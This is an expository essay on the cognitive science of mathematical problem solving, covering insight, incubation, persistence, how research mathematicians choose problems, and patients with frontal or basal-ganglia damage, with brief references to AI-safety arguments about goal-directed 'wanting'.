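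The usual explanation had been that people assume they must stay inside the square. Jones (2003), in *Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight*, describes how MacGregor and his colleagues tested the two accounts against each other by drawing the first line for people. Some got a horizontal line along the top row that extended beyond the square, and others got a diagonal that stayed inside it. People did better with the diagonal, although the horizontal line should have helped more if the difficulty were an assumption about staying inside, since it showed that the assumption was wrong. After the diagonal, the next two lines can cross only three more dots without leaving the square, compared with four after the horizontal line, so people find out sooner that their approach will fail. Chronicle, Ormerod and MacGregor (2001), in *When insight just won't come*, also reported that visual cues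 failed to help with the problem.

### Insight as restructuring

The other explanation treats insight as a distinct process. Günther Knoblich, Stellan Ohlsson and their colleagues proposed that people get stuck because their first representation of a problem contains an unnecessary assumption or groups together parts that they need to separate. They stay stuck until the assumption becomes less active in memory or the group breaks up. They then see what to do because a new representation has become available, not because they chose one that looked promising.

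Knoblich's group tested this with false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, which people had to correct by moving one stick. VI = VII + I becomes true if a stick moves from the VII to the VI, giving VII = VI + I. I = II + II is harder because the solver has to take a stick from the plus sign, turning it into a minus, to get I = III − II. People are used to changing the numbers in an equation but tend to treat the signs as fixed. The theory also predicts that splitting VII into V, I and I is easier than turning an X into a V, because the two sticks of an X mean nothing separately. Both predictions were right. Progress monitoring explains little here, because a problem solved in one move has no intermediate steps at which to judge progress.

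Jones compared the two theories using a game in which players slide cars forwards and backwards to get a taxi out of a crowded car park. In the hard version, the taxi has to move before its way out is clear, but players tend to assume it moves last. The results gave some support to both theories, though changes to the puzzle suggested that restructuring predicted performance better. *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* describes the dispute as still open.

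The theories may be partly about different things, since one better explains when people give up on an approach and the other what then has to change. The goal matters in both, because a solver restructures a problem after failing, and failing means not reaching the goal. But if Knoblich and Ohlsson are right, the goal has less influence over which new idea comes up than in Kaplan and Simon's account.

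### Taking a break

It is easier to test whether incubation helps than why it helps. In 2009, Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined 117 studies and found that breaks improved performance by 0.29 standard deviations on average, which means a typical person who took a break would do better than about 61% of people who worked straight through. The benefit was larger, around 0.65 standard deviations, on tasks that involve coming up with many ideas, such as listing unusual uses for a brick.

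Longer preparation before the break was associated with a larger benefit, which fits Poincaré's condition that conscious work comes first. On word puzzles, people gained more from a break with an easy task than from resting, while demanding tasks reduced the benefit. This counts against the idea that breaks work only by relieving tiredness. But people weren't necessarily working on the problem unconsciously, because an easy task could also help by taking their minds off a wrong approach.

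These were mostly short breaks from small puzzles. Savic's study of mathematicians proving theorems about semigroups, which included the topologist who went for a walk, is closer to research. When they got stuck, they sometimes stayed with the mathematics, for example by looking for a counterexample, trying a technique they had used earlier or working on another theorem in the notes, and sometimes left it to eat, walk, do unrelated work or sleep. Savic couldn't tell whether those who got unstuck after a break did so because of it, since nobody had to keep working for comparison. But a mathematician who goes for a walk because walks have helped before is exercising control, even though they can't decide what will occur to them on the walk.

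Hadamard advised beginners to put a problem aside for a while, and thought that following one idea too narrowly had made him miss several discoveries. Early in his career he found a formula but decided not to publish it until he could deduce something significant from it. One of his main results followed directly from the formula, but he was concentrating on proving a theorem of Émile Picard's and didn't see this. He reached the result four years later by a much more complicated route, and noticed the connection only when Johan Jensen published the formula. Hadamard compared good thinking to a hunting cartridge whose shot scatters enough to hit something slightly off the line of aim, but not so much that aiming is pointless.

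### Before the "aha"

Tabatabaeian, Deluna and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical insights as novel connections*, looked for signs of insight in recordings of six people finishing doctorates in mathematics. Each worked alone at a blackboard on two problems from the Putnam competition, and between them they said "aha" or something similar 24 times in about four hours. A researcher who didn't know the hypothesis noted each time a mathematician's attention shifted to an equation or drawing on the board. In the minute before an insight, 3.5% of these shifts introduced something new to the board, compared with 7.4% at times away from an insight. Before an insight, the mathematicians were mostly going back and forth between things they had already written, and making connections they had seldom made before.

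*An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights* (Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues, 2025) later measured how unpredictable these moves were. A move's surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is its probability given the mathematician's behaviour over the previous minute. A move with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of one quarter has a surprisal of 2. The average surprisal was 1.07 at ordinary times, 1.23 just before an insight and 1.25 just after. The probability of a typical move therefore fell from about 48% at ordinary times to 43% just before an insight. The rise in surprisal began more than two minutes before the mathematicians said anything, and it was larger than the rises that usually appeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the moves.

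One of the problems is to prove that among any twelve numbers between 1 and 12, some three are the side lengths of an acute triangle, one with every angle under 90°. Three lengths make an acute triangle exactly when the square of the longest is less than the sum of the squares of the other two. Put the twelve numbers in increasing order and suppose that no three make an acute triangle. Then each square, from the third on, is at least the sum of the two squares before it. The first two squares are more than 1, so the next ones are more than 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, and the twelfth is more than 144. That makes the twelfth number more than 12, which is impossible.

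A mathematician who was apparently working on this problem had drawn a line to represent the interval and, on the other side of the board, a triangle. She usually turned from the line to a list of numbers, but about 30 seconds before an insight she turned from the line to the triangle. Based on her recent behaviour, that move had a probability of 11%. The proof depends on connecting the interval to the triangle, because it uses a fact about triangles to work out how fast the numbers must grow.

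So some insights that seem to come from nowhere follow a change in what the person is doing. But the change is small and is an average, so it may not help much in predicting any particular insight. The researchers also counted exclamations whether or not the ideas were right. And these insights came while people were working on the problem, unlike Poincaré's at Coutances.

The recordings don't show what caused the insights. An idea may already have been forming unconsciously, or the mathematicians may have decided to try new combinations because they were stuck, which would be deliberate search. Tabatabaeian and colleagues add that the board may help, because someone can notice a connection by glancing from one drawing to another. In Scientific American's *Scientists See ‘Eureka’ Moments in Mathematicians’ Chalkboard Writings*, the physicist and mathematician Cristopher Moore suggested combining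 the method with detailed interviews about what the mathematicians were thinking at the time.

### What people say when they get it

Nasvytis and Fan (2026), in *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, had 189 people think aloud while they worked on five matchstick equations, with four minutes for each. One group got five equations that all needed the same kind of move, while the other got five that each needed a different kind. The first group's estimated success rate rose from 32% on the first problem to 75% on the last, while the second group's never rose above 39%. After their first success, people in the first group solved 84% of the remaining problems, compared with 44% in the second.

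In both groups, people talked for a larger share of the time on the first problem they solved than on the ones they had failed, and they considered about two fewer possible moves. Nasvytis and Fan took this to mean that their search had narrowed. The difference may partly reflect time, since failed attempts lasted the full four minutes and successful ones ended early. A clearer difference appeared after the first success, when people who kept meeting the same kind of problem began to name it or say they had seen it before. They did so in 2.1% of their remarks, compared with 0.3% during the first success. Such remarks were still rare, but they stayed close to zero in the other group.

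Nasvytis and Fan used the first correct answer as a stand-in for an insight and did not ask people whether they had felt one. Thinking aloud may also have affected the results. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks reported that it made people worse at insight problems, although Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg later found no such effect. The comparison between the groups is more secure because everyone was thinking aloud. It suggests that an insight helps mainly with problems that have the same structure. Nasvytis and Fan found no sign that practice makes people more insightful in general, but five problems are too few to rule that out.

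### False insights

Poincaré felt certain on the omnibus, and he was right. *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight* reviews experiments with word puzzles, anagrams, drawings and magic tricks in which solutions that came as insights tended to be more accurate than other solutions. One reason may be that people who work step by step can offer a half-finished answer when time runs out, while people who solve by insight have no answer to offer until the insight comes.

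The feeling of insight can also mislead. In 2020 Ruben Laukkonen and his colleagues gave people statements in which one word was scrambled. When people had an "aha" moment as they unscrambled the word, they were more inclined to believe the statement, even if it was false, although solving an anagram is no evidence that the statement containing it is true. Poincaré also said that his feeling of certainty sometimes deceived him, particularly about ideas that came to him in bed when he was half asleep, and that he found out only when he tried to write the proof.

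A mathematician who has a sudden insight still has to check it against the problem, and keeps or drops it depending on the result. Whatever produced the insight, this check is clearly goal-directed.

### Does a person do their own thinking?

The philosopher Galen Strawson argued in 2003 that very little thinking is action. To choose to think a particular thought, a person would already need to have it in mind, leaving nothing to choose. People can turn to a problem and bring their attention back when it wanders, but then they have to wait for thoughts to come. If he is right, Poincaré's idea at Coutances was less unusual than it seems, because the next line of a routine calculation also just comes to mind, only sooner.

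Thurston described his work in a similar way in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He wrote that he put a lot of effort into "listening" to his intuitions and associations. He did this by quieting and focusing his mind, because words, logic and detailed pictures could inhibit them. This effort didn't let him choose which ones came to him.

Wayne Wu replied in 2013 that an action can be automatic in some respects and controlled in others. Someone who reaches for a cup doesn't choose which muscles to contract or the exact path of their hand, but reaching is still something they do, because their intention determines where the hand ends up. Similarly, someone who tries to think of animals whose names begin with G doesn't choose whether "goat" or "giraffe" comes first, but they are still doing something, and they will reject "horse". A mathematician's intention to solve a problem can likewise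 determine what would count as an answer without determining which ideas come to mind.

This reply works well for the mathematicians at the blackboard, who were trying to solve a problem when their insights came, but less well for Poincaré, who was having a conversation. His insight is better described as something that happened to him because of what he had done earlier.

Yudkowsky's claim doesn't depend on who wins this argument, because it was about selecting outputs by their results, which a process can do without being anyone's deliberate action. But Strawson's point makes it harder to infer agency from inventiveness, because the step that looks most creative from outside may be the one the person controls least. A person also doesn't have to choose the question. It was enough for the students, the matchstick solvers and the mathematicians at the blackboard to adopt, for a few minutes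 or an hour, problems that a researcher had given them.

Poincaré chose his original problem, but his insights came from a process he did not control, and they helped determine what he worked on next. On the sleepless night, he found the functions he had been trying to prove impossible. He then realized from his ideas on the omnibus and at the seaside that there must be more of them, so he set out to find the rest.

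## What keeps a mathematician working, and who chooses the problem?

Schoenfeld (2012), in *How We Think*, acknowledged that his early recordings were limited because he gave people the problems to solve. His subjects also worked alone, with little need to consider anyone else, on a task that didn't change. Research mathematicians have to find a question, stay with it and decide when to stop, often without knowing whether they can answer it. Research therefore tests persistence and choice of aims in a way that a 20-minute session can't.

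### Twelve minutes and seven years

The high school students expected a typical homework problem to take 2.2 minutes and would allow about 12 minutes before calling a problem impossible. Schoenfeld traced these beliefs to their lessons. In a year of observing a dozen geometry classes, he never saw students work on anything he would call a problem. One teacher assigned 28, 45, 18, 27 and 30 exercises over five typical days. A 25-question test in a 54-minute lesson left about two minutes per question. The teacher told the class to know their constructions so well that they wouldn't spend a lot of time thinking about them.

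Giving up early makes sense on exercises like these, because a student who is still stuck after ten minutes has probably forgotten the method. But Schoenfeld found that students also gave up early on real problems, including some they might have solved if they had carried on. He also cites comparisons by James Stigler and Michelle Perry, who found that Americans were much more likely than Japanese people to attribute success in mathematics to innate ability. Teachers in Japan and China sometimes set problems that children probably couldn't finish in one lesson. How long people persist seems to depend partly on whether they have learned to expect effort to lead to success.

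In *How to Solve It*, Pólya wrote that a half-hearted effort may be enough for a classroom exercise, but that a serious scientific problem takes willpower that can outlast years of work and disappointment. He added that determination rises and falls with hope, and that people find it easy to continue when the solution seems close and hard when they see no way forward.

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is probably the best-known effort of this kind. The theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Wiles came across it in a library book when he was ten. As a doctoral student he put it aside, because he could have spent years on it with nothing to show, and studied elliptic curves, which come from certain cubic equations. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet, building on an idea of Gerhard Frey's, proved that any counterexample to Fermat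 would give rise to an elliptic curve that violated the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture. That conjecture links elliptic curves to a family of highly symmetric functions. Wiles could now approach the theorem through his own subject. He dropped his other research and worked on the conjecture for seven years, almost entirely in secret, because he thought spectators would ruin his concentration.

Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Experts quickly came to believe it on the strength of its main ideas, as Thurston noted at the time, but checking soon exposed a serious gap. Wiles spent another year trying to repair it, joined in January 1994 by his former student Richard Taylor. By September he was close to giving up, and tried to work out why his method had failed. While doing so, he realised that an approach he had abandoned three years earlier would fill the gap.

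Wiles needed persistence, because nobody could have done this work quickly. It is less clear that he needed his childhood ambition. He had wanted to prove the theorem for more than 20 years before Ribet's result gave him a way to start. Plenty of other people wanted to prove it too, and the judges of a large prize announced in 1908 received 621 attempts in the first year. An equally able mathematician whose employer had assigned them the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture would have needed Wiles's persistence but not his ambition. Even his last step came while he was pursuing the smaller aim of explaining a failure. His is also a single case, famous because it succeeded, and people who spend seven years on a great problem and get nowhere seldom have their story told.

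### Feelings about frustration

DeBellis and Goldin studied how solvers respond to frustration and why people can tolerate it. Their explanation involves meta-affect, their term for feelings about feelings. People enjoy being frightened on a roller coaster because they know it is safe. Similarly, a student who feels safe making mistakes can take frustration as a sign that a problem is deep and interesting, and even enjoy it. Students' values also affect how they work. According to Selden and Selden, DeBellis and Goldin noticed that students who feel they should already know something may guess, or use a plausible but unsuitable procedure, to avoid admitting that they don't understand.

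Selden and Selden also describe work by Douglas McLeod, who used a theory that emotions often arise when something interrupts a plan. He and his colleagues found that students not majoring in mathematics had similar mood swings as they made progress or got stuck, whatever they thought of mathematics in general. This fits the idea that feelings help solvers track their progress. Such feelings could concern only the current problem and fade when the session ends.

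Longer-lasting attitudes are harder to interpret. Hannula (2012), in *Emotions in Problem Solving*, reviews surveys in which people who like mathematics also tend to do better at it. A synthesis of 113 studies found that liking mathematics affected achievement more than achievement affected liking. A later study, which followed a larger and more representative sample of students over time, found that achievement had the stronger effect. Hannula concluded that each reinforces the other. If so, mathematicians may be persistent partly because they are good at mathematics, since people who succeed at it come to enjoy it and then spend more time on it. The fact that successful adults have both talent and drive therefore doesn't show that the drive produced the talent.

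Emotions also affect how people think about a problem. Hannula reports that good moods seem to help with the creative parts, while bad moods seem to help with reliable recall and routine steps, though the evidence is incomplete. Severe anxiety seems only to do harm, probably because worrying takes up working memory. Most of this research is about school mathematics, and it can't show what would happen to a solver who felt very little. Patients who have lost their initiative are a better test of that.

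### Finding a problem one can solve

Misfeldt and Johansen (2015), in *Research mathematicians' practices in selecting mathematical problems*, interviewed 13 men with tenured posts in pure mathematics. They asked the first four how they start work on a problem, and all four began talking about how they choose one. They then asked the others how they choose problems. One called choosing a problem the hardest part of his work. Another said that the greatest art is not to solve problems but to find the ones that he and his colleagues can solve.

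One mathematician listed three criteria for choosing a problem. He and other mathematicians had to find it interesting, and he had to have some expectation of getting results. Another said that most problems are far too difficult and that many of the rest are dull, leaving very few worth working on. One said he could now judge much faster than 20 years earlier whether he had a chance with a problem. New problems usually grew out of old ones, and one man had relied on the same main tool since his doctorate. Most worked on several problems at once, so that they could make progress on one while waiting for an idea about another.

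The interest of other mathematicians was the only outside influence that came up in every interview. One man put a line of research on hold because he had trouble publishing a result, although he and his collaborator found the work very interesting. Most said that funding and practical uses played little part, but one of them admitted that he had just designed a project with a slightly different angle than he would have chosen, to apply for a grant.

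A research mathematician's choice of aims is therefore less free than it sounds. Part of the choice is close to control, since estimating one's chances with a problem is much like deciding whether to spend another hour on an approach. The rest requires thinking about people, such as what colleagues will care about and who is better placed to solve part of the problem. This social thinking helps determine which theorem a mathematician tries to prove, but a supervisor could do it for them. The interviews share the weakness that Ericsson and Simon found in people's general statements about their own thinking. Misfeldt and Johansen also spoke only to people with secure jobs, which mathematicians who ignore their colleagues' interests may be less likely to get.

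### What Thurston's colleagues wanted

Early in his career, Thurston misjudged his colleagues by assuming they wanted answers. He began with foliations, which divide a space into layers, and quickly proved several major theorems. Within a couple of years, people were advising one another not to enter the field because he was "cleaning it out", and he soon moved on too. He thought that many good questions remained, and that people left because his papers were hard to learn from and because they wanted to understand the subject themselves and get credit for their own theorems.

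He behaved differently when he turned to three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that every such space has a certain kind of geometric structure, and proved it for a large class of them. He then put most of his effort into teaching people how he thought about the subject. He sent notes to about 1,200 people and was slow to publish some of his proofs, which left others room to find their own. The field thrived, though he regretted not having published more.

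Thurston enjoyed understanding mathematics, but he denied that mathematicians do it only for its own sake. He thought most of them have trouble staying excited about a subject without colleagues who share their excitement, even when they are making progress. He also noticed that people often become much more productive after proving a theorem that makes them known. Two of the causes he gave, confidence and attention, are about motivation. The third is the breakthrough itself, which helps because a new way of thinking usually works on more than one problem.

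This is a fairly high degree of broader agency, including reach, since Thurston deliberately changed what hundreds of other people could do. It helped him spread his ideas much more than it helped him find his own proof, which surprised topologists because few of them knew the geometry he was using. Grigori Perelman, who proved the whole conjecture in 2002 and 2003, worked on it largely alone and later turned down a Fields Medal and a million-dollar prize, so even work on this scale doesn't seem to require a desire for official honours.

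### When a group keeps the aim alive

Thurston compared mathematicians to a soccer team, in which one or two players score but everyone's work counts. In 2009 Gowers tested how far mathematicians could work as a team by inviting readers of his blog to look together for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. He called the project Polymath.

The version they worked on is about strings of the digits 1, 2 and 3. Replacing x in a template such as 1x2x with each digit in turn gives the strings 1121, 1222 and 1323, which form a line. The theorem is that for any fixed proportion, however small, every set containing that proportion of the strings of length n contains a line once n is large enough. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had already proved this with advanced methods, and Gowers wanted an elementary proof.

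Gowers asked people to post quick, unpolished thoughts and hoped that nobody would have to think very hard on their own. After 37 days and about 800 substantive comments from 27 people, he announced that they had probably succeeded. Contributors could leave for a week or drop an idea halfway, because someone else could pick it up. Gowers had also chosen the problem for them.

Polymath shows that a group can share persistence and the choice of aims, so that most of the people who supply ideas need little of either, but it doesn't show that a group can do without them. A small core that included Gowers and Terence Tao did much of the work, and several later Polymath projects faded without solving their problems. The successful project was also far shorter than Wiles's.

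### Are mathematical goals ordinary goals?

After his work on problem solving, Schoenfeld spent 25 years on a theory of how people decide what to do from moment to moment. He claims that resources (mainly knowledge), goals and orientations (beliefs, values and preferences) explain people's decisions in any well-practised activity. In familiar situations, people follow routines. Otherwise they choose roughly as if they were comparing expected values, which means multiplying how much they would value each possible result by how likely they think it is. Suppose a mathematician must choose between a 60% chance of a result she values at 2 and a 10% chance of one she values at 30. The expected values are 1.2 and 3, so she chooses the second option, unless she also dreads going years without publishing.

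Schoenfeld tested the theory mostly on teachers. Mark Nelson, a beginning teacher, asked his algebra class to simplify x⁵/x⁵. The students cancelled every x and insisted that nothing was left. Nelson knew that the answer was 1 and how to explain it, but he believed that explanations had to build on what students said, and no student would say "1". He was stuck until he misheard an answer as the right one. This orientation kept him from using what he knew, much as students fail to use what they know when they believe that problems take five minutes.

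In another lesson, a student surprised the physics teacher Jim Minstrell by suggesting an unusual way to average some measurements. Schoenfeld listed five ways a teacher might respond and worked out how well each fitted Minstrell's values. Minstrell's actual response fitted best: he made sure the class understood the idea and then explored it through questions. Schoenfeld used the same method to analyze an appointment with his doctor, and he thinks it would also work for cooking breakfast, including his decisions when his daughter asks for something fancy.

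Schoenfeld makes the strongest case from within the field that mathematical goals are ordinary goals. If he is right, a mathematician who drops an approach and a cook who changes a recipe are making the same kind of decision. But his evidence is weaker than his claim. He built his models from recordings of the same lessons they explain, and almost any decision can be made to look reasonable afterwards if one is free enough in describing the person's orientations. Research is also hardly a well-practised activity in his sense. Simon and Newell warned, too, that two tasks can call for similar behaviour without relying on the same mental mechanisms.

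Ordinary goals can also be small and short-lived. Someone making breakfast has a goal and usually stops when breakfast is ready. So even if mathematical goals are like any others, it doesn't follow that mathematicians need large ambitions.

### Does discovery need wanting?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who argues from neuroscience, thinks that new ideas require motivation to pursue some thoughts over others. In his model, one part of the brain proposes thoughts, other parts estimate how rewarding each would be, and the brain drops the unpromising ones. The rewards depend on innate drives based in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He argues that people who need a new idea can't look it up or try every possible thought, so they have to choose what to think about, which includes noticing what confuses them and wanting to resolve it.

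The recordings of expert solvers fit this quite well, since good solvers kept deciding which ideas deserved more time. But those decisions required only a preference for thoughts that helped with the problem. The drives behind such a preference usually extend beyond the problem. A doctoral student may want to please a supervisor, and Wiles wanted to fulfil a childhood dream. Over a single afternoon, though, both motives could favour the same thoughts about a proof. Byrnes's argument is better support for shared machinery, because the same process can turn to other subjects. Wiles chose which ideas about elliptic curves to pursue, and he also thought about how to keep his work secret.

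Nate Soares made a different argument about long tasks in 2023. He said a system wants something "in the behaviorist sense" if it keeps returning to the same target despite obstacles, and he made no claim about what it feels. Long tasks in a complicated world keep producing surprises, so he thought anything that succeeds at them will almost certainly show this kind of wanting. *The Road to Wanting*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, finds wantlike behaviour even in amoebas and thermostats. A thermostat's wantlike behaviour is very narrow, since it corrects the temperature of a room but does nothing about a power cut.

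Wiles fits Soares's description. He kept the same target through several changes of method, while Schoenfeld's students lost sight of theirs as they persisted with one method. Wiles faced both mathematical and practical obstacles. He overcame the gap in the proof by doing more mathematics. Teaching duties, curious colleagues and the need for a salary could have stopped him too, and to deal with those he needed a goal that also guided what he did outside mathematics. One person usually has to handle both kinds of obstacle, which may be why long mathematical efforts and broader agency so often go together in people. A long effort can continue without the broader agency if someone else handles the practical obstacles, as a university partly does when it gives a mathematician tenure.

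Polymath also fits Soares's description, but only as a group. It kept returning to its target although many of its members came and went. Soares could accept this, since he was talking about whatever completes the whole task. A machine that replaced the whole group would itself have to keep returning to the target, but that target would still be only a proof.

A recent test of AI systems almost completely separated solving problems from choosing them. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four systems ten unpublished research problems and up to 24 hours, with no further human contact. Expert referees accepted at least one solution to seven of the ten. People had chosen the problems, and the time limit determined when the systems had to stop. These tasks were much shorter than the ones Soares had in mind, since the human proofs ran to eight pages at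 most. Abouzaid and colleagues also consider finding good conjectures and concepts at least as important as proving results, but say they have no concrete proposals for testing AI systems' ability to do so.

A desire to solve one particular problem works less well for that part of research, because the problem often changes. One mathematician told Misfeldt and Johansen that his problems developed as he worked on them, and that the methods he found along the way often mattered more than the solution. Hadamard missed a major result because he was concentrating on a theorem of Picard's. A researcher therefore does better with a desire that outlasts any single problem, such as to understand three-dimensional spaces. Someone could have this broader desire without caring about credit, students or money, though they would probably find it hard to keep a job.

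## Can people solve problems when their wider agency is damaged?

Healthy mathematicians pursue goals both inside and outside their proofs, so it is hard to tell from watching them whether they could do the first without the second. Brain damage sometimes separates the two. Neurologists have described patients who stopped doing almost anything on their own initiative, and others who reasoned well but could no longer hold a job. Some of these patients took problem-solving tests.

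### What a dissociation can prove

A patient who loses one ability but keeps another shows a single dissociation. One such case can be enough to refute the claim that the surviving ability requires the lost one, at least in people who have already learned the surviving ability.

It is much weaker evidence that the two abilities use different mental processes, because one may be harder than the other. Suppose running a household and passing a reasoning test draw on the same resource, and the household takes 80 units while the test takes 50. After an injury that cuts the supply from 100 units to 60, the person can no longer run the household but can still pass the test.

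To rule this out, researchers look for a double dissociation, which needs a second patient who runs a household well but fails the test. If both tasks relied on a single resource, the first patient would imply that running a household takes more of it, and the second that the test does. Both can't be true, so there must be at least two things that damage can affect separately. The two abilities may still share a good deal of machinery, provided it is intact in both patients.

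### People who start nothing

In 1968 a previously healthy young man suffered damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of his brain after a wasp sting. The basal ganglia are clusters of cells deep in the brain that form loops with the frontal cortex. The French report of his case, *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981), describes a "mental vacuum" alongside almost normal intellectual capacities. The neurologist Dominique Laplane later called the condition auto-activation deficit. In 1989 Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients who had lost their drive but kept their intellectual function. Brain scans of seven of them showed reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex, although the main damage lay deeper.

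*Empty mind* (Baars, 2002) retells several cases from a later article by Laplane and Bruno Dubois. One man stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to begin, until his son told him to move. Another lay in bed for half an hour with an unlit cigarette in his mouth and, when asked what he was doing, said he was waiting for a light. The man with the wasp sting, who had been an active businessman, did almost nothing all day but could play high-level bridge when other people got him started. Bridge players have to work out who holds the hidden cards and plan the order in which to play their own, so this is probably the hardest problem solving in any of these reports. However, it is only an anecdote, and every card another player puts down is a new prompt to act.

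*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After several tiny strokes in the basal ganglia, he would sit in silence until his neurologist asked him a question, which he answered briefly and well. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he always said he had had no thoughts at all. His memory was intact and his intellectual functioning was high. He sometimes did some of his teaching, but only as a routine. He stayed like this for the seven years of the follow-up.

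The professor did badly on one test, the Wisconsin card sorting test. People sort cards by colour, shape or number, and have to work out which rule is correct from the examiner's replies of "right" or "wrong". He had not found the first rule after 50 attempts. The test is a small example of goal-directed search, because people have to think of possible rules and drop the ones that fail. His problem solving was therefore at least partly impaired, even though he answered questions well.

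A patient known as LD has the most complete set of scores. He was a 26-year-old kitchen assistant with eight years of schooling, and his circulation collapsed after a heroin overdose. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes his case over three years of follow-up. After he came out of a 15-day coma, he didn't talk or begin any activity unless prompted, and he said that his mind was completely empty. Several drugs failed to restore his initiative over the first 15 months. By the third year, he was choosing films, going shopping and having dreams again, and his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75%.

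| Test | Typical healthy score | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (choosing the missing piece of a pattern) | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal IQ | 100 | 79 | 84 |
| Listing words that begin with a given letter | 16 | 3 | 9 |
| Correct ways of sorting cards, found on his own | 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Sorting cards from explicit hints | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| Words recalled without hints | 39 | 15 | 13 |
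| Words recalled in total, including with hints | 46 | 40 | 40 |

LD's score on Raven's matrices, a standard test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, was average while he still lacked initiative. If his lack of drive had been lowering his score, the score should have risen when his drive came back. Instead it fell to 92, a drop small enough to be chance. This supports Ngo's guess that people without their drives would not be much worse at pattern recognition, which is most of what this test requires.

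However, people who take Raven's test choose from printed answers, while a research mathematician has no list of options. LD did much worse when he had to come up with the possibilities himself, by listing words or finding his own ways to sort the cards. Given explicit hints, he sorted cards as well as anyone. This is roughly what we would expect if Byrnes is right that people need motivation to choose which thoughts to pursue. Two of LD's weakest scores also improved as his drive returned, although his recall without hints did not.

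Riveros and colleagues instead attribute LD's lasting difficulties to damage in the upper part of the basal ganglia, and his recovery of drive to the survival of much of the lower part. They cite one earlier patient, with damage to a lower part, who had a behavioural disorder like LD's but no trouble with planning and mental control. Another, with damage to an upper part, had trouble with planning and mental control but still started things unprompted. The two cases form a double dissociation, though each comes from a separate report on one person. If this explanation is right, LD's trouble in producing ideas came from a second injury, and his loss of initiative may have reduced his ability to solve problems very little.

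### Patient EVR

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a different kind of loss in 1985. Their patient, EVR, was a successful accountant until he was 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour along with much of the lower and inner frontal cortex on both sides. His measured intelligence was still superior, and he did well on the card sorting test that the professor had failed. But he went bankrupt in a business venture, lost several jobs and divorced twice. Deciding where to eat could take him hours. He would compare menus and seating plans, drive to each restaurant to see how busy it was, and still be unable to choose. He remained like this for eight years, and because his test results were so good, some people thought he was faking.

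Unlike LD, EVR started things all the time, but he had trouble settling on sensible aims and acting on them. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested him again in 1991, asking him to think of possible responses to hypothetical social situations, foresee the consequences and work out the steps to a given social goal. He did at least as well as healthy people.

EVR is therefore a little like Ngo's imagined planner for hypothetical scenarios, which Yudkowsky thought would become dangerous once its scenario was the actual world. EVR lived in the actual world and still could not use his reasoning to run his life, so at least in people, running a life takes more than reasoning about consequences. It also takes a standard for choosing. A test question usually makes clear what would count as a good answer, whereas a person choosing where to have dinner has to decide how much the menu matters compared with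 the wait. Damasio later argued that emotions normally rule out most options before people start to compare them. If he is right, EVR needed his emotions much more for choosing a restaurant than for answering Saver's questions.

### Errands, budgets and a floor plan

EVR's difficulties showed up at home and at work, where nobody could measure them precisely. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, reproduced this kind of trouble in tests. They studied three people with head injuries who did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence. In one new test, the patients had 15 minutes to do some of each of six simple jobs, including sets of arithmetic problems. In the other, they ran errands in a London shopping street, such as buying a brown loaf and finding out what they needed to send a postcard, while following rules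 such as spending as little as possible.

All three had severe difficulty with both tests, mostly because they spent too long on one task and neglected the others. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation as explanations. They concluded that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind later unless something in front of them prompted it. The patients had trouble stopping the arithmetic, not doing it, because they had no cue on the page to stop. Many of Schoenfeld's students similarly had no cue to drop a failing approach.

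Real-life planning is harder still, because the planner also has to decide when the work is finished. In 1997 Goel, Grafman and several colleagues asked ten patients with frontal damage and ten healthy people to plan a young family's finances. The patients took reasonable individual steps, but they had trouble organising the problem as a whole and stopped before they had worked out the details or met all the family's goals. They also struggled with the lack of right and wrong answers.

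Three years later, the same two researchers reported on an experienced architect with damage to the right prefrontal cortex. They gave him two hours to redesign their laboratory space while thinking aloud, and compared him with a healthy architect of similar age and education. He understood the task, called it very simple and analysed it skilfully using his professional knowledge. But he didn't begin a preliminary design until about two-thirds of the way through the session, and then produced three separate fragments that he never developed or combined. Schoenfeld's mathematician also spent a long time on analysis, and it led him to a solution, but the architect could not move from analysis to design.

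Patients with damage near the front of the right frontal lobe have since shown similar trouble with real-life planning, but not with tower puzzles, in which people move discs or balls between pegs to reach a given arrangement. These puzzles specify the starting position, the permitted moves and the goal. Choosing a move that brings the pieces closer to the goal is the simplest form of means-ends analysis, and a person can evidently keep that ability while losing the ability to plan a building or a budget.

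Research mathematics resembles each of these two tasks at different stages. Proving a definite lemma is a bit like solving a tower puzzle, though much harder. Looking for the right definition, or deciding whether a half-proved result is worth finishing, is closer to the architect's task. Savic's topologist moved from the first kind of work to the second when he began to doubt his theorem.

### Is it all one loss?

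Frontal damage may often affect problem solving more than ordinary IQ tests suggest. Many of those tests rely partly on vocabulary and other knowledge, which people tend to keep after an injury. Fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, is more vulnerable. In 1995 John Duncan and his colleagues described three patients with frontal damage who had superior scores on an ordinary IQ test but much lower fluid intelligence. EVR's high IQ could hide such a loss, though his success at card sorting makes a large one less likely. LD's average score on Raven's matrices is more convincing, because the matrices test fluid intelligence.

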